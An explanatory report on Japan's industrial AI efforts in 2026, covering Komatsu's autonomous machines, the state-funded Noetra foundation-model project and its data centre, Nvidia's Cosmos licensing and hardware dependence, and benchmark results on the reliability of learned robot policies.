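On 31 July 2026, two weeks after Huang's visit, Komatsu and its software subsidiary EARTHBRAIN announced a partnership with AIM Intelligent Machines, an American company that adds its own equipment and software to bulldozers and excavators so they can work autonomously. Komatsu's Smart Construction service supplies the construction plan and the intended final shape of the ground. According to Komatsu, AIM's software then plans the method and the machine's route and carries out the job.

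| Komatsu machine or system | What the software does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Machine Guidance | Shows the operator the machine's position against the design | More than 9,000 systems delivered |
| intelligent Machine Control | Controls part of the digging or grading | More than 22,000 machines delivered |
| Mining trucks | Drives assigned routes | In commercial use |
| Quarry and construction dump trucks, with TIER IV | Drives without an operator | In development |
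| Bulldozers and excavators, with AIM | Plans and carries out earthmoving | In use at customers' sites in the United States; planned for Japan from 2027 |

The AIM partnership is further along than most of the July announcements, since machines are already working for American customers. Contractors can also add the technology to bulldozers and excavators they own, which makes it cheaper to try than buying a new fleet. Komatsu did not say how many machines are in use, how much soil they move compared with a skilled operator, or how often a person has to step in. It also did not explain how the machines detect workers on foot, which will matter especially on crowded Japanese sites.

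Komatsu's sales for April to June rose 14.7% from a year earlier to 1,043.1 billion yen, according to its *Consolidated business results for three months of the fiscal year* (2026). For construction and mining equipment, the company credited a weaker yen, higher prices and higher sales volume. It did not list autonomous machines among the reasons for its recent growth.

Caterpillar, Komatsu's larger American rival, does work directly with Nvidia. In January 2026 it showed a small excavator, the Cat 306 CR, with an AI assistant running on Jetson Thor (Gülen, *Caterpillar partners with Nvidia to put AI in excavators*, 2026). The assistant helps the operator find controls and diagnose faults, according to Nvidia, but the operator still does the digging. Caterpillar is also investing in Jetson Thor for its wider range of construction, mining and power equipment, according to *Caterpillar teams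 with NVIDIA to revolutionize heavy industry with physical AI* (2026), an article from IPLOCA, a pipeline contractors' association.

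## What is Noetra, and what is the Japanese state paying for?

Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki and Hitachi have also invested in a Japanese alternative to the American models they use now. Noetra will develop it, and its core members are SoftBank Corp., Sony, Honda and the computing and telecoms equipment company NEC. The Japanese state has commissioned the work and plans to keep the rights to the finished models, which Japanese companies could then adapt to their own machines.

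### Founders, investors and staff

The four core members formed the company in spring 2026 and each took a stake of more than 10%, according to The Nation Thailand's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (2026). The company's original name translates as "Japan AI Foundation Model Development". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reported that SoftBank and NEC would develop the model and Honda would be the first to use it, in self-driving vehicles. Sony was interested in robots and gaming hardware. The company planned to hire about 100 AI engineers.

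Its president is Hironobu Tamba, whom Asia Times describes as a senior executive officer at SoftBank known for promoting Japanese-made AI models.

Noetra has 44 investors, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, a joint announcement by Noetra and its core members. The announcement names 42 participating companies, including Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki, Fujitsu and Hitachi, the five large manufacturers that intend to join Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition. The list also includes the machine-tool makers DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak, three steelmakers, Japan's three biggest banks, and the AI companies Preferred Networks and Sakana AI, but not Komatsu.

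The announcement does not disclose how much each investor put in or commit the investors to using Noetra's models. Fanuc and Yaskawa already work with both Nvidia and Google, so a small stake in Noetra may be a cheap way to keep a third option open.

Many of Noetra's engineers are on loan from the core members, Preferred Networks and AIST (the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology). This lets Noetra start quickly with people who have built large models before. But their employers may want them back, since several of those employers develop their own AI models.

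### Why the government wanted one large project

Japan already had many separate AI projects. The government's Digital Agency planned to test language models from five Japanese companies for its own staff, according to its *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. A state programme called GENIAC has also helped developers pay for computing since February 2024. At the launch on 16 July, Tamba said Noetra was meant to bring Japan's scattered research together and offer the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI, according to a Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

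Cost was a major reason for pooling these efforts. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state agency, manages the project. Its *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画* ("Basic plan") argues that a competitive model needs so many GPUs that a private Japanese company would struggle to pay for them alone. Splitting the GPUs among several companies would also slow each of them down. If five companies had 5,500 GPUs each, a training run that took two months on all 27,500 would take each company about ten months, and each would have to collect and clean its own data.

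NEDO therefore asked for a single plan covering everything from basic language skills to models for real-world machines. Its *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026) ("Application guidelines") ruled out partial proposals. Applications were open from 24 March to 22 April, and news of the new company broke ten days before the deadline. NEDO chose one proposal, submitted jointly by Noetra and AIST.

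The industry ministry, METI, calls the project FRONTia and says it has two parts. In the "Development Track", Noetra builds the models, and in the "Exploratory Track", AIST leads research into methods that could improve them. 蕃新聞 reports that 13 research institutions will take part, including the Institute of Science Tokyo and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge.

The government also supports smaller robot research projects outside FRONTia, through GENIAC. NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）実施予定先一覧* ("List of planned participants") lists them. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions is developing a model for two-armed robots on production lines, Preferred Networks is working on indoor mobile robots, and Hitachi Construction Machinery on machines that clear rocks and dig. These projects could eventually build on Noetra's model, but for now they have to start from something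 else.

### Three models by 2031

Japanese fiscal years run from April to March, so fiscal 2026 ends in March 2027. Noetra plans to develop its models in this order:

| When | Model | What it should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| In stages from fiscal 2026 | Reasoning model | Understand Japanese, reason logically and follow instructions |
| By fiscal 2028 (ends March 2029) | "Omni-modal" model | Work with text, images, video and audio together |
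| Towards fiscal 2030 (ends March 2031) | "Real-world Native AI" | Also take account of space and the physical properties of objects |

The first model will be mainly a language model. It might turn a request to sort a bin of parts into a list of steps, but it could not guide a gripper towards a bolt. METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) ("Scenario for evaluating the project's effects") sets a modest initial goal of matching the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use. Those models keep improving, so the target will rise. As of April, METI had set no benchmark scores and had left them to expert committees.

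NEDO wants the second model to generate synthetic training data, which Nvidia's Cosmos already does. By March 2031, NEDO wants a model that can also reason about physical properties, as a world model does. A robot maker would still have to train a policy to control its own robot arm.

METI expects Japan's advantage to come from factory data. Language models learned mostly from the web, which has little information about how a bearing wears out or how hot a motor runs. Japanese factories have such records, and many of Noetra's investors own factories. But these investors have not publicly committed to sharing specific data, and a model trained mostly on public material would lose much of this advantage.

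METI wants Noetra to provide the weights of at least one model every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030. Nvidia calls these models "open" but, in the same announcement, promises the weights to "domestic model developers and enterprises", so they may not be open in the usual sense that anyone can download them. NEDO plans to keep the intellectual property from the Development Track. Japanese law often lets contractors keep the rights to state-funded research, but NEDO wants the models to be infrastructure that many Japanese companies share and no single company controls. Researchers on the Exploratory Track can keep their rights.

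METI wants 80% of the Japanese companies deploying physical AI to be using Noetra's model by fiscal 2030, either directly as a basis for their own models or through synthetic data. But it will count only companies that receive a certain amount of state support. The ministry could therefore reach its target by steering grant recipients towards the model, even if companies without that support choose Cosmos or Gemini.

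### A 140-megawatt data centre

Noetra will start by renting computers from providers in Japan, because construction of its own data centre is due to run from April 2027 to June 2028. 蕃新聞 reports that the data centre will be in Sakai, Osaka Prefecture.

Besides its roughly 27,500 Rubin GPUs, the centre will have 13,750 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs, which are general-purpose processors. They will fill 382 racks of 72 GPUs each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. The capacity of 140 megawatts works out per GPU as:

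140,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,500 = 5.1 kilowatts

A single GPU does not use that much by itself. The figure includes its share of the CPUs, network equipment, cooling and other systems. If the centre ran at full capacity all year, it would use:

140 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 1.23 million megawatt-hours, or about 1.2 terawatt-hours

That is roughly what 300,000 Japanese homes use, assuming 4,000 kilowatt-hours each. Actual use would probably be lower, because data centres rarely run at full capacity all the time. At an average load of 80%, the centre would use just under 1 terawatt-hour.

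The centre is very large by Japanese standards. The market research company IDC describes it as a national-scale platform in *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026). In the Japanese version, IDC calculates that the centre's theoretical performance in 8-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, will be at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, AIST's AI supercomputer.

Leading American companies already had much larger sites in 2025. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, more than eight times Noetra's. Elon Musk's xAI reported about 200,000 GPUs in Memphis, seven times Noetra's number, although they were older and slower. The gap has probably widened since, and Noetra's centre will not open until 2028.

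It should still be big enough to train a large model. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for training as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters that learned from 20 trillion tokens would need:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations

If each GPU performed 5 × 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second (an assumed rate, well below the theoretical maximum), all 27,500 would finish training in about ten days. A world model could take much longer because video contains far more tokens than text, but the centre is probably still large enough for Noetra to train a competitive model. Competitors with larger sites can run more experiments at once and serve many more users.

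The opening date could be a bigger problem. The centre will open about ten months before the omni-modal model is due, so Noetra will have to do much of the early work on rented computers. If construction ran six months late, Noetra would have only about four months to use the centre before the model is due.

### What is in the budget and what is only a target

Reports on Noetra mention several sums of very different kinds:

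| Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ¥387.3 billion | Fiscal 2026 | Budgeted for the project |
| About ¥1 trillion | Fiscal 2026 to 2030 | Planned, but later years need approval |
| More than ¥370 trillion | Up to 2040 | Goal for public and private investment in many technologies |

The first sum is the most certain, since METI included it in its draft budget for fiscal 2026 and confirmed on 30 June that it would provide the money, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. Bloomberg's *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026) converts it to US$2.4 billion and describes it as Noetra's allocation through March 2027. Noetra and AIST may receive slightly less than the full amount, because NEDO capped funding for the chosen proposal at ¥383.4 billion.

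NEDO is commissioning the work rather than subsidising a company's own project, although Jiji calls the money "aid". NEDO can therefore claim the rights to the models.

The ¥1 trillion is less certain. IDC reports it as the project's total, while 蕃新聞 describes it as a maximum. NEDO asked applicants for only provisional budgets for fiscal 2027 to 2030, and it can cut the funding or stop the project after yearly reviews. NEDO's first contract with Noetra and AIST was to run only until March 2028, three months before the data centre is due to open. The state would have to approve more money before Noetra could use the finished centre for the project.

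If the state spends the full ¥1 trillion, nearly 40% of it will be spent in the first year, fiscal 2026. The other ¥613 billion would average about ¥153 billion a year. IDC says more of the first year's money will go on building computing infrastructure than on running it, and that the first-year total is more than half of what Japan spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. Because fiscal 2026 ends just before construction starts, much of that money may go on orders and advance payments for equipment, though the public plans do not break it down.

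The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* noted that nobody has announced the price of the data centre. Dividing the whole first-year budget by 27,500 gives about ¥14 million, or US$87,000, per GPU. That figure is not an estimate of the chips' price, because the same budget also has to cover rented computers, research and staff, and later budgets could pay for part of the centre. At an assumed ¥20 per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a year at full load would add about ¥25 billion, or a sixth of the average annual budget for the later years.

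The ¥370 trillion is a target for combined public and private investment in AI and many other technologies. It is about 370 times the planned FRONTia total. The government has not budgeted this sum, and Noetra has no claim to it.

According to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026), the government also wants Japan to have 10 million AI robots in more than a dozen sectors by 2040 and more than 30% of the world market for such robots. METI plans to track how much private investment FRONTia attracts, but in April it had not set a target.

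### Is a national model worth the cost?

Supporters argue that manufacturers need a model they can train on confidential data without sending it abroad. SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, said in the joint announcement that companies must be able to use such data securely within Japan. A company can already do this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, so keeping data in Japan does not by itself require a national model. The argument is more convincing for companies that would otherwise use a foreign online service.

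Future access is a better reason. A foreign developer could stop releasing its weights, change the licence or drop a product, and a foreign government could restrict exports, a risk NEDO lists. Noetra's model would give Japanese companies an alternative and perhaps a better bargaining position, although the data centre will depend on Nvidia.

NEDO also argues that Japan, which imports most of its energy, should not leave the efficiency of its AI to foreign developers. This seems reasonable, but METI's estimate of the climate benefit, a cut of about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, says little about Noetra. To get it, METI multiplied Japan's emissions by the percentages that AI might save in each sector, which it derived from International Energy Agency reports:

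(340 × 9.6%) + (190 × 4.0%) + (310 × 6.8%) ≈ 61 million tonnes

The three terms are industry, transport and buildings. The result is an estimate for AI in general, and factories could make the same savings with foreign models.

Japan will spend a great deal on something that Nvidia already gives away. theCUBE Research, an American technology analysis company, argues that once AI runs the machines an economy depends on, renting it from a few American companies becomes a national-security risk. If so, a national model could be worth having even at a higher price. But it would need to be good enough to use, and a model that fails twice as often as Nvidia's Cosmos would be a poor substitute in a factory.

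Noetra's Rubin GPUs will also be older by the time its centre opens in 2028, the year Nvidia plans to introduce a later generation called Feynman. TechRadar has speculated that FugakuNEXT, Japan's next national supercomputer, could use Feynman chips around 2030. Noetra could reply that a newer chip is always on the way, and that Rubin GPUs will remain useful for years. Being one generation behind would mainly affect Noetra's electricity costs and the number of experiments it can run.

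The most serious doubt is whether Noetra can compete with Nvidia and Google. Nvidia released Cosmos 3.5 within five months of Cosmos 3, while METI only requires Noetra to release at least one model a year. By the time Noetra has a model for real-world machines, Fanuc and Yaskawa could have spent five years building products on models from Nvidia and Google. Noetra plans to compete by specialising in manufacturing, where its investors have data that foreign companies lack. This could work if the investors share enough data in time for the models due by 2029.

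METI has tried to limit the risk with quarterly checks and fuller reviews, in which outside experts help decide whether to request and release the next year's money. It plans to publish the results, apart from confidential details. NEDO is also paying for independent monitoring of the project and its foreign competitors because it believes the field changes too quickly to predict. Stopping the project would be harder once the state had paid for thousands of GPUs, so the reviews before construction starts are particularly important.

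### Progress by December 2026

Noetra began full-scale research in July, and NEDO planned to sign its contract in late August. Noetra and AIST have since presented their research plans at an international event, according to METI, and held a workshop with GENIAC participants who are preparing industrial data for AI. The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* reported that Tamba told Reuters the venture was a last chance for Japan to matter in the coming wave of AI.

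As of early December, Noetra was not known to have released a model or published benchmark results. METI's deadline for the first set of weights is the end of March 2027, just before construction of the data centre is due to begin.

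## Does building on Nvidia's open models make Japanese companies more independent?

Cosmos gives a Japanese manufacturer more control over its AI model and factory data than a closed online service would, but it does little to reduce the manufacturer's reliance on Nvidia's chips. That reliance matters more if it is hard to move a working robot to another supplier's hardware, and no company appears to have published the results of trying.

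Nvidia presents open models as a way for countries and companies to become independent. In the July release on its language models, Nvidia quoted Huang as saying that every company "should own and control its intelligence infrastructure". If a food company downloads Cosmos, trains it on recordings of its own packing line and runs it on a computer in the plant, Nvidia never sees the recordings. Nvidia also can't switch the model off or start charging for it, and the company's packing robot would keep working even if Nvidia went out of business. Nvidia has benefited from open weights in the same way, by building its two larger Cosmos 3 models on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

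Critics reply that open models only shift the dependence to hardware. The Next Web pointed out that these models run best on Nvidia's. The argument gets stronger the longer a company uses Nvidia's tools. After two years, the food company's simulated packing line is in Isaac Sim, its engineers know Nvidia's tools, and its robot policy has passed thousands of trials on a Jetson computer. The company could perhaps replace any one of these, but it would then have to test the others again. If it stays with Nvidia, it will have to pay whatever Nvidia charges for its next computer, even though the model was free.

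### What the Cosmos licence allows

Nvidia releases Cosmos 3 under a short licence called OpenMDW-1.1. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, published it in May and announced that Nvidia would use it for future versions of Cosmos and GR00T. In August, Dolan submitted the full text to the Open Source Initiative, which reviews and approves open-source licences (*For Approval*, 2026).

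Cosmos 3's licence lets a company use, change and sell the model without paying, in any line of business and on any make of chip. A company that passes on a copy must include the licence and the original copyright notices, but it doesn't have to publish its own changes. Yaskawa, for example, could adapt Cosmos to its robot arms, keep the adapted weights secret and sell them inside a robot. The licence also doesn't restrict the model's output, such as synthetic video.

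The new licence drops two conditions from Nvidia's earlier Cosmos licence. Companies had to display the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" if they sold a product containing the model or used its output to train another one. Users also had to follow Nvidia's rules on trustworthy AI.

The new licence carries a risk for companies with valuable patents or copyrights. A user loses all rights to the model if it sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. Sony Group, one of the 22 organisations on Nvidia's coalition list, owns a film studio. If Sony sued Nvidia over films in the training data and claimed that Cosmos infringed its copyright, it would lose the right to use Cosmos in its robots. A robot maker would also lose its rights if it sued a rival for infringing a patent by running Cosmos, but not if it sued over the rival's gripper.

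The widely used Apache 2.0 licence has a similar clause, but only for patents, as Dolan acknowledged. Duan (2026), in *For Approval*, objected that users of a model cannot know in advance which claims they are giving up. This is a fair point, because nobody can tell from the model's 64 billion parameters whose videos it was trained on. According to a reply defending the clause in the same discussion, it covers only claims about the licensed model itself. For a robot maker that has no plans to sue over Cosmos, the clause probably matters less than the lack of a warranty. If a third party claims that Cosmos infringes its rights, the robot maker has to deal with that claim itself.

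The licence covers only the version a company has downloaded. Nvidia has not promised to keep improving Cosmos or to release every later version on the same terms. A manufacturer could keep using an old version indefinitely, but might fall behind competitors that pay for a newer one.

Nvidia may soon also own the main site for downloading Cosmos. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced in September that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. He promised that users would not need Nvidia's chips. A week earlier, TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) had reported growing concerns about the site's neutrality. The purchase makes little difference to Cosmos, since anyone may already keep and share a copy. It could matter more for competing models, because developers download many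 of them from the same site.

### What a company could replace

A robot that runs on Cosmos has six main layers, and they differ a great deal in how hard they are to replace.

| Layer | Who supplies it | Terms | What replacing it would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Ordinary purchase | Converting the software, then testing speed and accuracy again |
| Simulator | Nvidia | Partly open source | Rebuilding and retuning the simulated scenes |
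| Base model | Nvidia | OpenMDW-1.1 for Cosmos 3 | Repeating the post-training on another model |
| Adapted model | The robot maker, integrator or factory | Owner may keep it private or sell it | Retraining from the original recordings |
| Factory data | The factory, sometimes with the robot maker | Depends on their contract; Nvidia gets no rights through the licence | Recording the work again |
| Robot controller | Fanuc, Yaskawa or Kawasaki | Proprietary | Usually buying a different robot |

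The factory data is the most important layer for a company to keep. If a company replaces Cosmos with another base model, its adapted weights become useless because they are adjustments to Cosmos's parameters, but it can still train the new model on its recordings of human operators. Without them, it would have to start by recording its operators again. Nvidia's longest tutorial run took about 17,400 GPU-hours, which would cost around $70,000 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. A large manufacturer could easily afford that, though it would also have to pay for new trials on the robot.

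Using open weights does not by itself keep a manufacturer's data in the factory. Nvidia offers coalition members its DGX Cloud service for large-scale training, and a manufacturer that accepted would normally have to send its recordings there. To avoid this, it needs enough computers of its own or a provider in Japan that it trusts.

The simulator is harder to replace than the model. Nvidia has published Isaac Sim's source code, but the program relies on parts of Omniverse that are not open source, and it needs an Nvidia GPU with ray-tracing hardware. Open-source alternatives such as Gazebo and Google DeepMind's MuJoCo can run on ordinary processors. Engineers who switched could keep the shapes of machines and parts, but would have to set up the friction, cameras and lighting again. Fanuc is in a better position than most because it also has its own simulator, ROBOGUIDE.

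Factories' dependence on robot controllers is much older, and in this case the supplier is Japanese. A car-parts factory with 200 Fanuc arms already needs Fanuc's controllers to run them. If one robot policy could work with arms from several makers, the factory would depend less on Fanuc and more on whoever supplied the policy and its chips. This could make the factory more independent but the robot maker less so.

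For now, the Japanese robot makers do not seem to depend much on Cosmos. In its August fact sheet, Nvidia (2026) listed 40 developers that publicly use the models, including Hitachi but not Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki or Fujitsu. The list may be incomplete, but what these companies have shown so far relies more on Nvidia's Jetson computers and Isaac software than on Cosmos.

The companies also differ in how much they rely on Nvidia's chips. Fanuc lets customers connect an AI computer of their choice, so changing supplier need not affect the robot. Yaskawa builds an Nvidia module into the MOTOMAN NEXT controller, so it would have to redesign that part of the product to change supplier.

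### Would Cosmos run on another company's chips?

It probably would, but no test of Cosmos 3 on another company's chips appears to be public, so the loss in speed or accuracy is unknown. Nvidia's fact sheet lists only three generations of its own GPUs as supported hardware.

Engineers could probably convert the models to run on other companies' chips. Cosmos 3 works with PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, open-source programs for building and running AI models that also support GPUs from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. The models' weights are numbers, which any chip with enough memory can multiply. Engineers would have to replace any code written specifically for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. They might also lose some of the speed of Nvidia's 4-bit models, which use a number format that its recent chips process directly.

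Nvidia's own timings show how much speed a robot could afford to lose. The Cosmos 3 Edge policy takes 1.53 seconds on the largest Jetson Thor module to plan a batch of movements that lasts 2.13 seconds:

2.13 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 1.39

A competing computer could therefore take up to 39% longer before the arm had to pause. At the slower rate of 5 positions a second, it could take about four times as long. A company with a slower job therefore has much more choice of computer than one that wants fast movements.

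### What Nvidia gains by giving models away

Nvidia makes nearly all its money from data centres. It can profit from a free robot model if the model leads developers to buy or rent more GPUs for training, simulation and synthetic video. Nvidia can therefore afford to give away software that a company selling only software would have to charge for.

The figures for robots are hard to separate. In its results for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) began combining robotics and cars with PCs, game consoles, workstations and mobile-network equipment under the heading Edge Computing. The last separate figure for cars is for the previous quarter.

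| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data centres | Cars and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $62.3 billion | $0.6 billion (cars only) |
| 26 July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | Part of $7.2 billion for Edge Computing |
| 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | Part of $8.2 billion for Edge Computing |

The January total comes from Nvidia (2026) and the split from Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong hyperscaler, enterprise demand*. The July figures come from Nvidia's August results (2026). Nvidia reported the total and data-centre revenue for October, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the Edge Computing figure.

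In the quarter ending in January, Nvidia earned less from cars than it did from data centres in an average day. Cars brought in 1.1% of its revenue for the full year to January, or about $2.3 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report*.

Those figures leave out data-centre GPUs that customers use to develop robots and self-driving cars. Nvidia told investors that physical AI as a whole brought in more than $6 billion that year. It also reported over $30 billion from sovereign AI, its term for national AI projects. Nvidia therefore took in about five times as much from countries seeking independence in AI as from robots and self-driving cars, although the two categories may overlap. Noetra's order is an example of the overlap. If each of its 27,500 GPUs cost $40,000 (an assumed price), the order would bring Nvidia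 $1.1 billion.

This commercial interest doesn't make Nvidia's argument wrong. Nvidia has good reason to keep Cosmos free and easy to adapt, since more users mean more demand for its chips, but much less reason to help those users move to AMD. Its incentive to keep Cosmos free could weaken if robot models became valuable enough to sell.

### What the robot makers could lose

If a model can do most of the work of setting up a robot, the model's owner can charge for that work. Suppose a robot cell costs ¥10 million, half for the arm and controller and half for programming and installation (the numbers are invented). A model that cut the cost of programming and installation to ¥1 million would save ¥4 million. The customer would keep some of the saving, and the model's supplier would probably take the rest. The robot maker would still receive ¥5 million at best, and might have to cut its price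 if the model worked just as well with a cheaper arm.

Skild AI and Generalist, two founding members of the same coalition, develop models for robots. They would likely be among those to benefit if customers came to see the robot arm as a standard part.

The Japanese makers' controllers give them some protection. Fanuc's motion-control software is still closed, so Fanuc can decide which functions to open to outside AI. But if it opened too few, developers could choose another maker's arm. The ROS 2 driver that makes Fanuc's robots easy to use with AI also makes it easier for customers to move that AI to another maker's robots.

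Service may be the robot makers' stronger advantage. When a robot arm stops working, the factory needs a technician and spare parts, which companies that only develop models don't have. Fanuc has service staff around the world and over a million robots installed. A model company would need years to build anything similar, so it will probably want to work with the existing makers.

These makers' operating data could also be valuable to Nvidia, which lists no recordings from their robot arms in Cosmos 3's training data. The makers could offer some of it in return for better terms or a model that works especially well on their arms. But much of the best data comes from customers' factories, and those customers may refuse to share it. Nvidia can also turn to ABB and KUKA, which use its software too, so no single Japanese maker can delay Nvidia's plans. The makers would have more influence if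 they agreed on common terms for sharing data.

### The alternatives in 2026

Google is the most established alternative for Fanuc and Yaskawa, which already work with it. Google designs its own data-centre chips, so a company that uses its models relies less on Nvidia for training. But Google does not publish the weights of its Gemini Robotics models, so customers cannot freely copy or change them. A customer would gain a second supplier but have less control over the model than with Nvidia's open ones. Yaskawa's Google-based system also still uses an Nvidia GPU in the robot.

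Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is an American model with open weights. It scored lower than Cosmos 3 Nano on Nvidia's RoboLab benchmark, but the gap might shrink or disappear after post-training on one factory job. A company that has kept its recordings could therefore realistically switch to π0.5. But its developers' published instructions also call for an Nvidia GPU.

China has capable open models too. Spirit v1.6, from the start-up Spirit AI, performed about as well as Nano on RoboArena. A Japanese factory could run such a model without sending data to China, but some customers would object to its origin. A company that wants to avoid Chinese technology would also have to rule out Cosmos 3 Nano and Super, because both started from Alibaba's model.

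Japanese alternatives are less advanced. Noetra's model for real-world machines is not due until the year to March 2031, and it will be trained on Nvidia chips. AIRoA, a Japanese association that collects robot data, intends to join Nvidia's coalition. Japan's own language models often rely on Nvidia too. According to Nvidia, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions trained its "homegrown" Sarashina models with Nvidia's software libraries, and the Tokyo company Stockmark based its document-reading model on one of Nvidia's models. These companies control their finished models, but they would need to do more work before they could train the next ones on different chips.

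Sakana AI's Fugu sends each task to whichever of several language models suits it best, which makes any one supplier easier to drop. Doing the same with robot policies would be harder, because each policy needs its own post-training and physical trials on every type of arm.

Japanese companies also design AI chips. Preferred Networks has its MN-Core processors, and Renesas sells chips for robots with cameras. Renesas's RZ/V2H can recognise objects, but its peak computing speed is less than a tenth of the largest Jetson Thor's. Fujitsu is developing a general-purpose processor, Monaka, and has agreed to connect it to Nvidia's GPUs. For large robot models, the more practical substitutes for Nvidia's chips are American ones, from AMD or Google in the data centre and from AMD or Qualcomm beside the robot. Switching to these would give a Japanese company a choice of suppliers, but the chips would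 be subject to the same American export rules as Nvidia's.

### A test that would settle the argument

A coalition member could move a working robot's policy from a Jetson to another company's computer and publish the results. The arm, cameras, parts and policy would have to stay the same. The company would compare the share of successful picks, the time per pick and the cost of the hardware, and count the hours its engineers spent on the move.

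The robot trials would need about 430 picks on each computer to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 95% to 90%. At 10 seconds a pick, that is about 72 minutes per computer. The main unknown is how much time the engineers would need. If two engineers finished in a month and the robot worked almost as well, Nvidia's claim about independence would look much stronger. If a large team needed a year, or the arm kept pausing, the critics would be largely right about the hardware.

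In a second test, the company would replace the base model, training π0.5 or another open model on the same recordings and comparing its performance with that of Cosmos on the same job. Neither test would help a manufacturer that had given up the right to reuse its own recordings in a contract. Fujitsu could run both tests on its planned platform to show what it means by "sovereign".

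## How reliable and safe are robots run by learned models?

Some robot policies now complete simple tasks almost every time after training on a particular job. In most tests on physical robots, though, robot policies still fail too often or work too slowly for a production line. The best-documented factory result comes from a system that uses learned models only for the parts of a job that a conventional program cannot handle.

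### What a factory needs

A robot that completes a cycle every 30 seconds around the clock performs 2,880 cycles a day. At a 99% success rate, it fails about 29 times a day, and at 99.9%, about three times. If a worker needs two minutes per failure, clearing them takes nearly an hour a day at 99% and about six minutes at 99.9%.

Errors also compound when a job has many steps. If a robot has to complete twenty steps in a row and succeeds at each one 99% of the time, its chance of finishing the whole job is:

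0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%

To finish 99% of such jobs, a robot would need a success rate of about 99.95% at every step, assuming that one failed step ruins the job. A robot that can detect a missed grasp and try again will do better, but each retry takes time.

Some failures are also much more serious than others. A dropped bolt may hold up the line for a few seconds, while a finished motor with a loose cable inside could reach a customer.

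### General policies on physical robots

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot policies on four kinds of robot in September and October 2026. For each of 20 tasks, operators recorded 100 demonstrations in the same place and on the same robot later used for the test. The researchers trained each policy on these recordings and gave it 25 attempts per task. The table shows average success rates for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

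| Robot | Examples of its five tasks | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | Stacking bowls, standing a bottle upright | 82% | 78% |
| Franka, a research arm | Opening a drawer, closing a laptop | 42% | 84% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | Sweeping with a dustpan, stacking cups | 20% | 94% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | Carrying a box, folding a towel | 0% | 0% |

On several tasks, including the sweeping, π0.5 succeeded in all 25 attempts, which shows only that its failure rate on each is probably below about 12%. To support a claim of 99.9% reliability, a robot would need to complete about 3,000 cycles in a row without a failure, which would take 25 hours at 30 seconds each. The researchers also had to stop two tests for safety reasons, one of them after GR00T had made nine attempts at a task with a microwave door.

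Success rates were far lower without training on the specific task. Evaluators at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, made up their own tasks and ran 5,699 comparisons, each between two systems. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. The average success rate was 31% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest. General AI models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as the specialised robot policies.

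Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September, is one of the organisations behind the test. GR00T's results were mixed and show no sign that the deal influenced the scores.

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks and kept companies out of the official evaluation. They tested ten policies on three two-armed robots, giving each policy ten attempts at each of 18 tasks. Three people scored every attempt without knowing which policy had made it. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 attempts, and GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 1.7%. People who controlled the same arms remotely succeeded every time, so the arms were capable of the tasks.

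π0.5 scored much lower here than in the other test, though both used 100 demonstrations per task. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. On one robot, π0.5 stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but never inserted a charger. The researchers also seem to have trained one model per robot on all six of its tasks, which is harder than training it on one.

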